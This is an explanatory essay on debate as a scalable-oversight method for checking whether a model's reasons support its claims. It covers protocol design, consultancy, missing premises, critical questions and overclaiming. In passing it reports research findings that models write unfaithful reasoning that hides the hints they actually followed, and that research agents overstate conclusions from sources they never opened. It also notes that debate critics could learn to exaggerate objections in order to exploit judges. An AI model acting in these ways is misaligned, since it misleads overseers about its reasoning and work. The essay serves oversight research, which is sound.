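# Debate as a way of checking whether a model's reasons support its claims

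## Claims, reasons and the basic debate set-up

In AI safety research, debate is a method for using one AI model to check another's work. One model argues for an answer, a second argues against it or for a rival answer, and a judge who could not have checked the answer alone reads the exchange and decides. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018).

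Debate is meant to solve a problem of supervision. Developers train models partly on human feedback, which can be no better than the person's ability to tell good work from bad. For some tasks, a person can show the model what to do. For others, such as getting a robot to do a backflip, a person may be unable to demonstrate the task but can still recognise success. Human feedback becomes unreliable when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to spot. A second model could point out such a flaw, but its objection may itself be mistaken, and somebody then has to point that out in turn. In a debate, these objections and replies continue until the judge can settle whatever is left. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long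 report on public policy, which a reader who does not understand the science has no good way to grade.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to get true answers, based on the conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Most experiments score a debate by whether the judge picked the correct answer, so they do not measure whether the debate also shows that a model's stated reasons support its claim, which is a slightly different question.

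### Claims, reasons and support

A claim is a statement that a model puts forward for others to accept, and a reason is a statement it offers in the claim's favour. Philosophers call the reasons in an argument its premises and the claim its conclusion. What counts as support is less settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), premises may guarantee that the conclusion is true, make it more probable, or make it more acceptable. Acceptability is the most useful notion for model outputs because many of them end in a recommendation. Support is therefore the degree to which the stated reasons, if true, make the claim acceptable.

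To justify believing a claim, a reason must be true as well as lead to the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* gives the example of inferring "frogs are not reptiles" from "frogs are mammals". The conclusion is true and follows from the reason, but nobody should believe it on that ground, because frogs are not mammals. A critic can therefore attack an argument either by denying a reason or by granting the reason and denying that it leads to the claim.

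Take an invented case. A school district asks a model whether to expand a tutoring programme, and the model answers:

> Scores rose 8 points at 12 schools that adopted the tutoring programme, so the district should adopt it everywhere.

The reason comes before the comma and the claim after it. We can ask three questions about this sentence. Is the claim true, meaning that adopting the programme everywhere is the better course? Do the scores at 12 schools support the claim? Did those scores lead the model to recommend expansion?

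The answers can differ. The programme may be excellent even if the 12 schools are poor evidence of that. Or the district might run a careful trial that gives it every reason to expand, then see the expansion fail because it cannot hire enough tutors. The model may also have recommended the programme because the prompt mentioned that the superintendent likes it, and would have done so whatever the scores were.

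Researchers discuss this last possibility using the term "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes in one of its prompts. Models often give unfaithful explanations. In experiments that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt, and the models frequently followed it without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

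Debate is a poor way to find out whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. The critic and the judge usually see only the model's words, not the process behind them, and the 8 points are an equally good or bad reason for expansion whatever led the model to cite them. Researchers test faithfulness by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes, or by changing the facts that the reasoning called decisive and checking whether the answer changes, as in *Position* (2026). In the tutoring case, they would tell the model that scores stayed flat and see whether it still recommends expansion. Irving and colleagues suggested a variant of debate in which each debater can read the other's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. That would give a critic some evidence about the process, but the standard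 protocols don't include it.

### One debate, step by step

Suppose the judge is a district official who knows the schools well but has no training in statistics. The model that wrote the tutoring sentence is the proposer, and that sentence is its proposal. A second model, the critic, objects that the sentence gives no scores for schools without the programme. If scores there also rose by 8 points, say because the test was easier that year, tutoring explains none of the rise.

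The proposer's rebuttal is that scores at the 12 schools had been flat for three years before tutoring began. This answers part of the objection, since it counts against a slow improvement at all schools. The critic replies that an easier test would raise scores all at once, even after years without change. The proposer has no figures for the other schools, and the official concludes that the reasons given do not support the claim.

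The official might never have thought of comparison schools, but could see why they matter once the critic had raised them. The debate also narrowed the dispute from whether the district should expand the programme to whether scores rose elsewhere, which somebody can look up. The verdict does not settle whether tutoring works. If the official had been asked whether expansion is a good idea, they could have read the same exchange and reasonably answered "probably". The question being judged therefore depends on the judge's instructions. Irving and colleagues suggested the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", which could apply to either question.

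### Choices in the design

In the tutoring debate, one answer is under attack, but in the original game both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner, with one side's gain being the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient counter to Alaska.

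When debaters defend rival answers, the judge learns which answer has the better case, but learns less about whether that case is good enough, since a weak argument can beat a weaker one. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) addresses this by letting the judge stay at 50-50 when one debater has answered every point but has not made a complete case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes the rival answer. A proposer writes a solution, a critic assesses it, and the judge rules on that solution alone. This set-up is better suited to checking whether reasons support a claim. Rival answers are probably common in experiments because scoring is easy when one answer is known to be right and the other wrong.

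Designers also have to decide who chooses each debater's side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. An audience member at Bowman's talk objected that people usually seek the truth through something closer to peer review, in which authors argue for what they believe. Bowman answered that we can generally trust people to mean what they argue, but shouldn't assume this of a language model. To Bowman, a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect, seemed the closer comparison.

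Other protocols let the models choose what to argue. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses an "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer that the same model gives when asked directly, and its opponent automatically gets the other answer. Elasky and colleagues go further and let their critic agree with the proposer. Whether the critic can agree affects what a judge can learn from an objection. A critic that must object will always find something, so the objection's existence is no evidence and the judge has to weigh its content. Disagreement is some evidence when the critic could have agreed, though a lazy judge may then take the critic's word for it.

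If debaters take turns, the last speaker may have an unfair advantage because the other cannot reply. If they write simultaneously, each seeing only the earlier rounds, neither has that advantage, but every reply comes a round late. Irving and colleagues thought simultaneous play might be noisier and harder to learn, and suggested, as an alternative, having the agents debate twice with the order swapped. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used simultaneous opening statements and alternating turns after that.

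In their protocol the judge, a person, also decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues scored the judge by

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 on the correct answer gains about 0.17 and another round costs 0.05, so a round that does this is worth having. The formula rewards correct belief and nothing else. A judge who reaches 0.9 through a bad argument scores exactly as well as one who got there through a good argument.

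Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected to need models that predict human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues used weaker models in place of people throughout, while Khan and colleagues tried both human and model judges. Khan and colleagues also tested an interactive form of debate in which the judge can question the debaters after each round.

Finally, a debate can be used to check an output or to train a model. Someone who wants to check the tutoring recommendation needs the critic to find the flaw in that particular recommendation. In training, the verdict becomes a reward. In Bowman's set-up, if the judge ends up 75 per cent confident in one debater's answer, that debater gets a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses self-play, where a model debates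 copies of itself. An occasional wrong verdict probably does little damage in training, but a consistent bias in the judge is much worse because the model can learn to exploit it.

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate for training, and they note that once a model is in use, the debate can stop after the model states its answer. The district would then receive "adopt it everywhere" without a critique, and would have to trust that earlier debates had taught the model to make only claims it could defend.

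### Consultancy

Judges may do well after reading debates because of the opponent, or simply because they heard from somebody who knows the material. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to separate these two explanations. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge asks questions. The consultant has an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's length limit, so that the judge could read as much in each round as in a debate. Comparing the two protocols therefore shows the difference an opponent makes. With only a consultant in the tutoring case, nobody would mention the schools without the programme unless the official thought to ask.

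Consultancy is also a stand-in for ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce whatever scores well. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the first model learns to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of this training, because the expert deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, in everyday use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge. Such a person may simply defer to the model, a habit that *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls automation bias and that consultancy can cause.

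Kenton and colleagues concede that the even split between right and wrong answers makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant gets half the questions wrong, and few real assistants are wrong that often. Kenton and colleagues therefore also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give. Elasky and colleagues use this as their main baseline. It is a fairer comparison, but on Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks the consultant chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88 per cent without examining any reasons. High accuracy under open consultancy is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise when reasons support an answer. The judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong is much more informative.

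### Discussion that ends in a vote

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure with no judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes multi-agent debate, in which several models each answer a question and give their reasons, then read the others' responses and answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer is taken as the group's answer. No model has a side to defend or an opponent to beat. The aim is a better answer from the group, whereas judged debate aims to help someone who knows less than the debaters make a better decision.

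Most of the gain from debate seems to come from voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion among five models with a plain majority vote on their first answers, over seven benchmarks. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the plain vote averaged 76.9 per cent and the best form of discussion 73.8 per cent. Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent counts its peers' answers and shifts its beliefs accordingly. They prove that an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next (a martingale). Some agents move towards the truth and others away from it, with no gain on average.

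We can learn little about judged debate from that result, because the agents in their mathematical model respond to how many peers gave each answer, not to the reasons. It does show what a vote leaves out. If four models out of five favour expanding the tutoring programme, the district learns how often such models recommend it, but not what happened to scores at the other schools.

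## Missing premises: what an argument leaves unsaid

The critic in the tutoring debate won by noticing that the proposer had left out a premise. The rise in scores at 12 schools is a reason to expand the programme only if scores would not have risen without it, and the proposer never said so. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme.

Most real arguments are enthymemes, meaning that they leave some premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a model write out the premises behind 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers and language models. On average, about 41 per cent of those premises did not appear in the original text. A critic who says only that an argument leaves something out is therefore nearly always right, but the criticism isn't useful yet, because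 whether an omission matters depends on what is missing.

### Harmless, disputed and unfillable gaps

The tutoring argument leaves out the premise that the district wants higher scores. Nobody would dispute that premise, and a report that spelled out every such premise would be unreadable. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, connect such omissions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give no more information than is needed.

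The argument also assumes, without saying so, that tutoring caused the rise and that the other schools are similar enough for tutoring to work there too. Both may be true, but a reader could reasonably doubt either, and is less likely to if they go unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk cite an analysis of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly let dubious suggestions pass when a slogan only implied them, but objected immediately when pilot versions stated them outright. An unstated premise can also be plainly false. Someone who refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day is assuming that the vaccine causes infertility.

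Sometimes no plausible premise would connect the reasons to the claim. Suppose the model had written that scores rose by 8 points at the 12 schools, so every pupil in the district will gain 8 points. That follows only if every pupil gains exactly the average, which nobody believes. The critic should then ask the proposer to weaken the claim. When the missing premise is disputed, such as that tutoring caused the rise, it makes more sense to ask for evidence. If the district finds that scores at its other schools stayed flat, the original claim gains support without being changed.

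### Why validity is no test

An argument is valid if its premises, when true, guarantee its conclusion. It is tempting to find the missing premises by adding statements until the argument becomes valid. Unfortunately, one addition always works. If $P$ stands for all the stated premises together and $c$ for the claim, we can add "if $P$, then $c$":

$$P,\; P \rightarrow c \;\vdash\; c$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "logically entails". In the tutoring case, the added premise would be "if scores rose 8 points at 12 schools that adopted the programme, the district should adopt it everywhere". This premise makes the argument valid, but the official learns nothing from it. A similar premise would make it valid to conclude from one dog bite that all dogs are vicious. Pastor and Oostdijk, who credit this objection to the philosophers Govier and Hitchcock, use validity only to check that a reconstruction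 has no steps missing.

Ryu and colleagues' results show that establishing an argument's validity tells us little about it. In their system, GAAR, a model writes out the premises and conclusion and translates them into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the argument is valid. A model then checks the reconstruction against the original text, and the system tries again if either check fails. For arguments that were never meant to be deductive, GAAR uses the trick above, adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true."

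GAAR's reconstructions scored 100 per cent on validity, but so did those of an older system, AAR. When a model judged which system's reconstructions kept closer to the original argument, AAR won only 21 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. GPT-5.2, which was just asked to write out the premises, produced valid reconstructions only 81 per cent of the time but won 49 per cent of its comparisons with GAAR. A human expert agreed with the judging model on 89 per cent of a sample of 120 comparisons.

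### What makes a reconstructed premise fair

Ryu and colleagues ask that a reconstruction represent the argument accurately and include every premise the conclusion depends on, and nothing else. They found that the older system misrepresented premises in 44 per cent of its reconstructions, included unnecessary ones in 48 per cent and left out essential ones in 20 per cent.

A critic may be tempted to make the missing premise too strong. If someone means that a particular medicine reduces cold symptoms, and the critic takes them to mean that all medicines do, the critic easily refutes an argument nobody made (a straw man). In the tutoring case, "tutoring raises scores at every school" would be an unfair premise to attribute, because the recommendation could still be right if tutoring failed at one or two schools. "Scores at the 12 schools would have risen less without tutoring" is fair, because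 if it is false, the 8 points are no longer a reason to expand the programme.

A fair premise also has to add something. Pastor and Oostdijk reject any premise that merely restates the step from reason to claim, which rules out "if $P$, then $c$". It doesn't have to be true, though. The infertility premise is false, but it is still the right reconstruction, because without it, wanting babies is no reason to refuse the vaccine. Writing it down shows what a reader would have to believe for the stated reason to support the claim.

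Debate has an advantage here over an analyst working alone, who has to guess what the person making the argument meant. In a debate, the proposer can answer "I'm not assuming that", but then has to explain how the argument works without that premise.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

The argumentation theorists Walton, Reed and Macagno catalogued about sixty common patterns of everyday argument, which they call argumentation schemes. Schemes are defeasible, meaning that an argument that fits one has provisional support, which further information can defeat (*TRACE*, 2026). Each scheme comes with critical questions about how that pattern tends to fail. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a friend to skip sunscreen today because a Dr Smith has said that nobody needs it in May. This is an argument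 from expert opinion, so we should ask whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and whether Dr Smith might be biased.

The tutoring recommendation fits the scheme for practical reasoning, which runs from a goal and a means to an action:

> Goal: the district wants higher scores.
> Means: adopting the programme everywhere would raise scores.
> Conclusion: the district should adopt the programme everywhere.

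Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, list the questions for this scheme: whether the goal conflicts with other goals, whether another action would achieve it more efficiently, what else the action would bring about, and whether the action is practically possible. For the district, this means asking whether tutoring would take time from music and sport, whether smaller classes would do more for the same money, and whether there are enough tutors to hire.

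Laying the argument out like this also shows that the proposer's only stated reason, the 8 points, is evidence for the means, not the means itself or the goal. Using it as evidence takes a further argument, which fits the scheme from cause to effect. The argument is that a school's scores generally rise if it adopts the programme, and the remaining schools would adopt it, so their scores would rise. The questions to ask about this scheme are how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors could interfere.

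An official who asked how strong the generalisation is would only come close to the critic's objection, because the list doesn't mention comparison schools. Somebody still has to know that an easier test can raise scores everywhere. The lists also omit many valid questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) found that only about a quarter of the valid questions models produced matched one of Walton's. Many of the others were about what a term meant, and Walton's lists for those schemes include no questions of that kind.

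### Models that ask critical questions

In the 2024 study, two small models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, produced 495 questions about 21 contributions to political debates. Only 28 per cent were both relevant and able to weaken an argument in the text. Some challenged positions the speaker didn't hold. Others were too general, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?", which one could ask about any argument.

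Calvo Figueras and Agerri then built a larger dataset of 220 texts from debates and online discussions, with almost 5,000 questions, some from Walton's templates and some from a model. Journalists and fact-checkers rated each question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, unhelpful if it was legitimate but unlikely to do so, and invalid if, for instance, it was unrelated to the text or rested on bad reasoning. Agreement between the raters was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, and just under 57 per cent of its questions were useful.

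These ratings measure whether a model can find a place where an argument might fail, but not whether the argument is in fact badly supported there. For example, "Did scores also rise at schools without tutoring?" would count as useful even if the answer were no, which would help the proposer.

Thirteen teams competed on this dataset in 2025 (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). Each system wrote three questions for each of 34 texts. The winner scored 67.6, with 69 useful questions out of 102, and the better of the organisers' two baselines scored 52.9. One question is worth about a point, so small differences between teams mean little. Three of the top four teams found argumentation schemes helpful, but two others tried them and left them out, one because the questions became rigid and formulaic.

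*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning team's method, in which one model writes eight questions and another picks the best three. In tests with small open models, 59.3 per cent of the picks were useful, compared with 55.9 per cent for random picks. Choosing with the ratings already known would have reached 93.5 per cent. The first model therefore nearly always wrote at least three useful questions, but the second picked useful ones only slightly more often than chance.

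### Supplying the premise and testing it by logic

A critical question only points towards a gap, but other researchers have a model state the missing premise. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) give a model a premise and a claim, and it returns one to three intermediate statements. Software translates the premise, the claim and these statements into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the claim follows. Since ordinary sentences rarely repeat each other's exact words, the system treats two phrases as equivalent if they score high enough on a measure of similarity in meaning.

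Feng and Hunter tested this on cases from two datasets where the claim ought to follow. On everyday arguments, the system recognised that it did in 28 per cent of cases with no added premises and in 56 per cent with three from the model. On short stories with a missing middle, the rate rose from 50 to 72 per cent. The premises that came with the datasets hardly helped, raising the rate on everyday arguments only from 28 to 29 per cent. The model's premises probably helped more because a chain of short statements gives the system more phrases to match. If so, the gain partly reflects wording, and we shouldn't take it as showing that the model's premises were better.

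The follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), uses 112 short argumentative texts. The system has to decide whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or is unrelated. Adding premises raised accuracy from 43 per cent to 55 per cent, where guessing would give 33. However, Feng and Hunter told the model beforehand whether the statement supported or contradicted the claim, and it wrote premises to fit. This shows that a model can supply a connection when told that there should be one. A critic has to judge whether the connection is sound, and a model that can connect almost any reason to almost any claim could just as easily help a proposer to defend a bad argument.

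### People disagree about what is missing

To score a critic on finding missing premises, an experimenter needs to know which premises are missing. Pastor and Oostdijk tried to establish this for 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration. At least three trained annotators read each tweet, decided whether it left out a contentious premise or conclusion, and wrote down the argument in full. Most of the annotators found doing this for more than two hours a day excruciating.

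The annotators' agreement on whether anything was missing was 0.516, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.453 when they also had to say whether the missing part was a premise or a conclusion. Agreement on this harder question ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mostly depending on who the annotators were. For example, one tweet expressed outrage that somebody had used false data to recommend a children's vaccine. One annotator added the premise that such conduct is an outrage and calls for action, another added a premise about a political agenda of control, and a third thought nothing was missing.

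Some of this disagreement came from fatigue and error, but Pastor and Oostdijk argue that some was legitimate, because readers bring different background assumptions to the same words. The models they trained on these judgements did no better. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) stayed at about 0.67 whatever they changed in the training. The models were good at recognising tweets with nothing missing but rarely flagged the others. These were small models, and a current large one might do better, but there would still be no agreed answer to compare its output with.

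Tweets are a hard case because the annotators couldn't see the rest of the thread or question the author. A policy recommendation gives a critic more information. Still, a judge who sees no missing premise where the critic sees one isn't necessarily wrong.

### Would an opponent bring the gap out?

The argument for debate is that an opponent will expose missing premises that the judge would overlook. This assumes that the opponent has a motive to look for these gaps, can find them, will explain them so that the judge sees why they matter, and won't invent others.

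The rules give a critic a motive to expose weaknesses if one side's gain is the other's loss. None of the studies above tests this, because no model in them was arguing against an opponent for a judge's verdict on the claim. The motive can fail when both arguments lack the same premise. Suppose the rival debater recommends smaller classes because scores rose at schools that introduced them. Neither debater has comparison schools, so neither gains by mentioning them, and the judge never hears about the gap. A critic with no answer of its own to defend doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the set-up with a single proposal.

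The best direct evidence is for models' ability to find gaps. Small open models could nearly always produce three useful questions out of eight, and current models are far stronger. But the texts were mostly political debates, and finding a gap in a technical argument may require specialist knowledge.

Evidence that the judge will recognise an important gap is weaker. The model Favero and colleagues used to pick questions did little better than chance, and when Calvo Figueras and Agerri had models rate the usefulness of questions directly, agreement with human ratings never exceeded 0.1. Those models saw only the question, whereas a critic in a debate can explain why an easier test matters. People may do better, since the Italian voters objected once the suggestion was made explicit, and the people who reviewed Pastor and Oostdijk's annotations found it easier to assess a reconstruction than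 to write one. But voters already have views on taxes and immigration, while our official has none on comparison schools. None of these studies measured whether a judge's verdict changed after a critic named the gap.

The assumption that critics won't invent gaps looks the weakest to me on this evidence, because whatever motivates critics to find gaps also motivates them to invent some.

Most arguments leave out a good deal, so a critic rarely needs to lie. It can pick a harmless omission and make it sound serious, and training on judges' verdicts may teach it to do so if the judges are persuaded. One remedy is to limit which objections count. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a protocol in which a model faces only the critical questions for the argument scheme it chose and is scored on its replies. A critic under that rule would have less room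 to invent objections, but it also could not raise valid questions that Walton's lists leave out.

Even if all of this works, an opponent may not be necessary. The official could ask a model to list the assumptions behind the recommendation, which takes less computation and gives the model no incentive to exaggerate. None of the studies above compares such a request with an adversarial critic. The closest is the shared task, in which one team had models debate which questions to ask. That team scored 54.9, two questions better than the baseline, but used a different model from the baseline's. A proper comparison would use the same model for both methods and include some well-supported arguments, to measure how often each method raises a false alarm.

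## Overclaims: conclusions stronger than their reasons

A critic who finds a gap in an argument can ask the proposer for more evidence or a weaker claim. A weaker claim makes sense when the proposer has overclaimed, that is, made a claim that is broader, more certain or more causal than the reasons allow, or exaggerated the size of an effect. Suppose scores rose 8 points at 12 schools after tutoring began. "Tutoring raises scores at every school" overstates the scope, and "Scores will definitely rise at the next school to try tutoring" overstates the certainty. "Tutoring raised scores by 8 points" overstates causation, because the test may have been easier that year. "Tutoring transformed results" overstates the size if the test is marked out of 800.

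An overclaim can also come from combining claims that are each supported separately. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, describe a report that concluded that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together keep response times down. There was evidence that each technique could help in some settings, but none about using all three at once.

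### Weaken the claim or add support

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "qualifier" for the part of an argument that states how strongly the reasons support the claim. In his example, which *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* retells, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The argument needs "presumably" because people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, but not always. *The Toulmin pattern*, a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, defines the qualifier as "the degree of force which the data confers on the claim". Purdue OWL's *Toulmin Argument* also lists "some" and "many" as qualifiers, though these limit a claim's scope instead of its certainty.

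A proposer can always gain support by claiming less. If a claim $c$ entails a weaker claim $c'$, then for any evidence $E$,

$$\Pr(c' \mid E) \ge \Pr(c \mid E).$$

The claim that tutoring raised scores at the 12 schools is at least as probable as the claim that it did so and would also raise scores everywhere else. "Tutoring might help somebody" is even more probable, but the district can't use it.

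The tutoring recommendation could be repaired in either of these ways:

One way to fix an overclaim is to weaken the claim: "Scores rose 8 points at 12 schools that adopted the tutoring programme, so it may have helped there, and the district should check scores at its other schools before expanding it." Another is to add support: "Scores rose 8 points at 12 schools that adopted the tutoring programme and stayed flat at the other schools, so the district should adopt it everywhere."

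Even with "probably" added, the claim that tutoring raised scores is an overclaim if an easier test could explain the whole rise. The better-supported version may also need a narrower scope, since the other schools may differ from the 12.

The proposer can weaken the claim using only what is already in the debate, but supplying the missing premise about other schools requires data that the proposer may not have. When the evidence is fixed, as it is in most experiments, weakening the claim is often the only honest reply to a good objection.

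### Scoring how far a claim exceeds its evidence

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that scores overstatement in scientific papers. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models picked out the evidence for each claim from the rest of the paper, then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Each model scored every claim once using only the paper and again with each of its peer reviews. Adding a review raised the score by 0.028 on average.

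Two people with PhD-level expertise each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. James and colleagues then tested how well other models could predict the scores, using a measure where 1 is an exact match. The best models without special training reached 0.49. Training raised a small open model from 0.32 to 0.58 when it could see the figures as well as the text. But the target scores were averages from the original eight models, so 0.58 measures agreement with those models. The human ratings are only a weak check on whether those models were right.

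James and colleagues also reworded one claim several times without changing the evidence. The trained model gave 0.85 to a version that said "formally prove", since the paper contained only experiments, and 0.1 to a version that said "our observations suggest". Toulmin's idea of a qualifier would lead us to expect this difference, but we would also see it if the model had only learned to associate the word "prove" with overclaiming. A better test would keep the wording the same and change the evidence.

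Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026), in *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, examine claims of novelty. In their system, GPT-4o extracts these claims from a paper's introduction, finds the matching passages in the methods section and writes a review of whether the methods support the claims. They used reviews of 182 conference papers to identify common criticisms, then tested the system on 20 of the papers. Four scientists compared its reviews with the human ones, without knowing which reviews the system had written about that paper and which were decoys about another.

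Evaluators gave the system an average of 3.29 on a scale where 3 means it caught about half of the human reviewers' concerns and 5 means it caught all of them. The more experienced evaluators gave it 3.75 on average, and the less experienced gave it 2.83. On an automatic measure of similarity, the system matched the reviewers most closely on novelty. Ballakuraya and colleagues give no accuracy figure, because nobody established which novelty claims the methods supported. The human reviewers may have missed some overclaims and complained about claims that were fine.

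### Overclaims in models' own reports

Models overclaim when they summarise other people's work. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

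Singha Roy and colleagues studied newer models writing research reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a "skeptic" agent searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judging model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, the judge rated as misleading 23 to 32 per cent of conclusions from the two GPT-5.6 models, about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 per cent of those from Gemini Deep Research. A person who rescored a sample agreed with the judge on only 62 per cent of the conclusions it had flagged. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the gaps between systems are large.

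Some of this overclaiming happened because the models hadn't read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, so they relied mostly on search excerpts. A model that reads only abstracts has a similar problem. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), a model rated the strength of claims in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, it tended to rate claims in abstracts as stronger than those in discussion sections.

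Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Giving the models only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. This method doesn't need an opposing debater, so anyone who proposes debate as a way to reduce overclaiming should have to show that debate works better.

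### Critics overclaim too

An objection that a claim goes too far can itself be wrong. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, checked 800 statements from peer reviews of 84 machine-learning papers. Two models read the discussion between the reviewers and the authors and labelled each statement, and a person settled any disagreements. The final labels were 27 per cent supported, 39 per cent partially supported and 24 per cent not supported, with the rest undetermined. Two human annotators independently labelled 300 of the same statements, and their consensus matched the original labels in 90.3 per cent of cases.

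The large "partially supported" group suggests that reviewers often have a point but overstate it. However, these labels depend on what the authors said, and authors have an interest in disputing criticism. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also had the statements labelled from the manuscript alone, 45 per cent were undetermined, so a judge who can read only the paper will often be unable to tell whether an objection is fair.

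Models did badly at this task. Given the whole manuscript, the best of five models matched 44 per cent of the manuscript-based labels, about what it would have got by always answering "not determined". None matched more than 38 per cent of the human labels, but this test was harsh, because the annotators had read the authors' replies and the models hadn't. The models were also small, and current models would probably do better.

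The models' mistakes on an easier test are more worrying for debate. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues took statements directly from papers, so "supported" was always the right answer, and inspected 150 errors. In 83 of them, the model had found the right passage but refused to call the statement supported because a fine detail, such as an exact count, was missing. A critic or judge that did the same would report overclaims where there are none.

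### Debating a factual claim

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps verify factual claims. In its system, DebateCV, two models use the same evidence, one to argue that a claim is true and the other to argue that it is false. A third model, the moderator, summarises each round and stops the debate once the arguments no longer change. It then chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence.

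He and colleagues tested debate on 500 claims that human fact-checkers had already assessed. They compared it with a single model, a vote among three models, and two models that worked together without taking sides. In the comparison below, GPT-4o moderated the debate and did the checking in the other methods, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the debating.

| Method | Accuracy with the fact-checkers' evidence | Accuracy with evidence from a search |
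|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Vote among three | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Two models cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 75.8% | 57.4% |

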